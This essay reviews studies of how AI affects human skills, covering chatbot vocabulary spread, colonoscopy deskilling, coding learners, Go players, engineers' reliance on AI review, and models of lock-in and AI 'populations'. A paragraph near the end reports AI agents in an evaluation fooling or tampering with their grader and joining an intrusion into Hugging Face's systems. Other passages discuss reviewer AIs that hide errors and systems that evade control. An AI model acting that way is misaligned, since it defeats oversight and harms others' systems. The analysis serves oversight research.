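Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They based the estimate on a combination of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, whose use had risen and fallen in the same way as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than estimated, and those on education and business podcasts used it about 30% more. There was no rise in sports podcasts.

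Use of "delve" fell after the middle of 2024, and in science podcasts it ended up 15% below the comparison level. By then people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of a chatbot, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Speakers had corrected a machine's influence on their speech without any rule or institution, apparently because they did not want to sound like a chatbot. But they could only do this for words they had noticed, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" are still used more than they were before.

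The podcasts cannot show whether people got the words from a chatbot or from one another. So Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

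Saying "mug" harms nobody, and people pick up words from one another just as they do from AI models, but with the models, more people learn from the same few sources. New models also learn from recent human language, which older models have influenced, so model makers can no longer treat it as an independent record of how people speak. An engineer who retrained a model on today's podcasts would find that its vocabulary matched its users' better, much as the error shrinks with each round of performative prediction.

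### Doctors after the AI is gone

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites an analysis of trials with more than 30,000 participants, in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 Polish study of how the introduction of AI affected doctors' unaided skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The study was observational, so differences in patients or season may have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani,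 a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

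| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. They seemed to keep about half of this gain afterwards, but they were seeing different patients by then, and almost none of it remained once the researchers adjusted for the change. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn something lasting from the AI, but the result confirmed neither such hopes nor the fears about its effects.

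The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they had used the AI than before, and the data are compatible with a change between a 24% fall and a 12% rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. The Polish doctors' odds had fallen by 31%. The two studies counted different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a large and general loss of skill now looks less likely than it did in 2025.

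Doctors at a hospital that always has the AI could lose some unaided skill and still find more adenomas than before. The loss would matter if the system failed or the hospital wanted to stop using it.

### Learners and Go players

AI may keep beginners from learning a skill, as well as weakening the skills of experienced workers such as doctors. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested its effect on learning at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a trial published in January 2026. They asked 52 software developers to write programs with an unfamiliar code library and gave half of them an AI assistant. All of them then took a test without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on the programming, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

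How people used AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Those who asked it for explanations did about as well as the people without AI, and those who let it write the code did much worse. Each subgroup had only a few people, and they chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The test also came straight after the task, so it measured what people learned in an hour rather than what they would know after a year on the job.

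Players of the board game Go have learned from AI for much longer. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Hardly any professional would have considered its 37th move in the second game. Lee won the fourth game with an equally unexpected 78th move. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) describes this as the start of a chain in which people and programs keep adapting to each other. Researchers later trained a program to find a weakness in superhuman Go systems, and amateurs learned from it how to exploit that weakness. In 2023 one of them, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading system without a computer's help during play.

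In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players in games between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had hardly improved for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, and players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. The researchers used a Go program to rate the moves. This is a reasonable measure in Go because the program's moves win games, but in most fields, taking the standard from the technology under study would be a reason to doubt the result.

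AI improved Go players' judgement and made them more inventive. It may also have changed what some of them were playing for. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Other professionals kept playing and can still enjoy the beauty of a good game, which MacIntyre would call an internal good, but none of them can now be the strongest player, human or machine. This is the clearest lasting change of purpose in any of these cases, though the only evidence for it is Lee's explanation of his retirement.

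### Engineers who check what they rely on

People who build AI systems are among their heaviest users. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. On average, they reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive as a result. About a quarter of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building small tools that had not been worth the time before. This fits Marx's view that the tasks people can imagine depend on the powers they have.

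Most of them said they could completely hand over no more than a fifth of their work. They had to check the rest, and some worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check it. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision".

The figures are the engineers' own estimates, and engineers can be poor judges of their own speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. With AI they took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. When METR repeated the trial, it had trouble measuring how much the newer tools helped, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This is modest evidence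 about people's power to withdraw from a technology, since within a year programmers who could have worked without AI had become reluctant to do so, even for a paid experiment.

Suppose a system writes code with 100 serious errors in it. An engineer working alone would catch 80 of them, and a second AI system would catch 90. If the two work independently, only about 2 errors get through. But if the engineer comes to look only where the second system has flagged a problem, 10 get through. That is still better than the 20 she would have missed alone, so her trust in the second system is reasonable, and her employer will record fewer missed errors. But she no longer catches anything the second system misses. If it shares a blind spot with the first system, or has an incentive not to report errors, she won't discover the problem.

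*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites reports of a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that involved about 1,200 AI agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Airlines have faced a milder form of this problem. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot was wearing down their skills. An AI company could similarly have engineers review a random sample of code without AI help, then compare their findings with those of the AI reviewers. The company would also learn whether its engineers can still do the job, which it can't learn from their own impressions. But these reviews would take time, and a company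 in a race would be tempted to skip them.

### A conference that asks for videos

The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The committee therefore introduced experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

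The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 conference had 1,665. Because each person could submit at most five papers, the rise cannot be explained by a few people sending in dozens each.

A good paper used to be evidence that a result was true and that its authors understood it. With AI, authors can now produce a good paper with a true result they don't understand. The committee chose to keep rewarding understanding and to look for new evidence of it. This was corrective control, and it came quickly. Rewarding true results alone would have been reverse adaptation. The new rules may not work, since an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. The reviewers who apply them also have twice as many papers to read, which gives them a strong reason to let AI do more of the reviewing, and they may come to depend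 on the technology that made the rules necessary.

### A model of skill and adoption

These studies cover different periods. The players in the word game waited three minutes, the Polish doctors had used AI for about three months, and the podcasts run for more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Dehaene's readers had been reading for decades. None of the experiments followed people long enough to tell whether AI had permanently changed what they wanted. Two papers from late 2026 use mathematical models to explore what could happen over longer periods.

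*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) starts from two findings. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that AI help improved people's short stories but made the stories more alike. Liu and colleagues found in experiments that AI help with mathematics and reading could leave people doing worse when they worked without it.

In the model, each person works either alone or with AI. Her skill, s, lies between a minimum, η, and 1. If x is the share of people using AI, the two ways of working are worth

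alone: b_h × s

with AI: b_a − c × x^α

Here b_h and b_a are the basic benefits of working alone and of using AI, c measures how much AI-assisted work loses in value when many people produce similar things, and α sets how that loss grows. A person's skill, s, rises towards 1 at a rate ε × (1 − s) while they work alone and falls towards η at a rate ε × (s − η) while they use AI. People sometimes compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Occasionally they switch between working alone and using AI at random.

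The parameters are b_h = 1, b_a = 0.6, c = 0.25, α = 1 and η = 0. In the simplest version, everyone's skill is close to the average, which settles at 1 − x.

| Share using AI | Average skill | Value of working alone | Value of working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

AI use dies out below a tipping point of about 53% and spreads to nearly everyone above it. People end up with 0.35 each when they could have had 1.00, and nobody gains by going back to working alone for a day. Arthur's model also produced lock-in, but his adopters stayed capable, whereas here people are locked in because using the technology has weakened them.

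Moving to AI is also easier than moving back. With a little random switching, a population that mostly works alone tips over to AI when b_a rises to about 0.93, but people go back only when b_a falls to about 0.33.

Frigerio and colleagues then let each person's skill depend on her own history. People who work alone stay skilled even when most others do not, so working alone keeps more of its value and lock-in weakens. The size of this effect depends on ρ, the rate at which skills change divided by the rate at which people switch. The boost that lost skill gives to AI use shrinks from b_h(1 − η) to b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 1, the two tipping values move to about 0.79 and 0.96, and when ρ exceeds about 2.8, lock-in disappears. But when people rarely switch, they also divide into a highly skilled group and a dependent one, so a policy that removes lock-in may increase inequality.

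In the model, only the sameness of AI output limits AI use. Removing that sameness makes widespread use harder to reverse, even though more varied output would seem to be a good thing.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people look only at how others are doing now. In the bottom row of the table, someone who went back to working alone would start at zero, but if she recovered half her lost skill every two months, she would pass 0.35 in under six weeks. A person who can see six weeks ahead could escape the lock-in. The second assumption is that AI use always lowers skill, which was not true of Go players. With these figures, the simplest version of the model would have no lock-in if AI users kept more than about 73% of full skill. In the most worrying evidence available, the Polish doctors kept 79% of their detection rate after three months.

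### A model of people and AI as two populations

Lo and Zhao treat AI systems as a population that grows by natural selection, because companies make more copies of systems that earn more. All of a copy's earnings can go towards making further copies, or a fraction c can go towards helping people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", a narrower use of the word than usual.

Helping is costly, so selection might seem bound to remove it. But copies of one model share the same weights and infrastructure, and in any generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits all of them at once. People then restore some copies. They restore a helpful one with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they can tell the two apart. Some systems can also restore themselves. If h_A is their own capacity to do so and h_H is people's, the share of helpful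 behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is the help that selfish copies get by mistake, and the third is the effect of AI systems needing people less. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives:

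| How often people judge correctly (s) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (h_A/h_H) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0% |

Below an accuracy of about 86%, helpfulness disappears even if the systems cannot restore themselves at all. Even when some helpfulness survives, people in the model do better with AI than without it only if helpful copies do more good than selfish ones do harm. If one helpful copy does as much good as one selfish copy does harm, more than half of the copies must be helpful, and the share in even the best row of the table is far below that.

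Rewards in ordinary times work much better than rescue after a failure. If people judged helpfulness with 95% accuracy, they could make full helpfulness the fastest-growing behaviour by giving the copies they judge helpful extra resources worth about 11% of their normal yield. Punishment is riskier because, when people judge imperfectly, very strong restrictions on systems they judge selfish can favour systems that only look helpful or that evade control. Helpfulness also fades if the restrictions end and nothing else rewards it. People may also stop judging, because it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

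The analogy with natural selection is loose at present. Companies choose which models to train and copy, which is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, and a breeder can change what she selects for in one generation. The analogy becomes more relevant as AI systems gain more control over where copies run.

A more serious gap in the model is that copies cannot change what people consider helpful. Working with a biased program made Glickman and Sharot's participants worse judges, and Röttger and colleagues' writers preferred text that misrepresented them. If AI has such effects on the people who decide which systems to restore, the systems themselves can change s. Systems that happened to lower it would be restored more often than they deserved, and the people who restored them would believe they were rewarding good behaviour.
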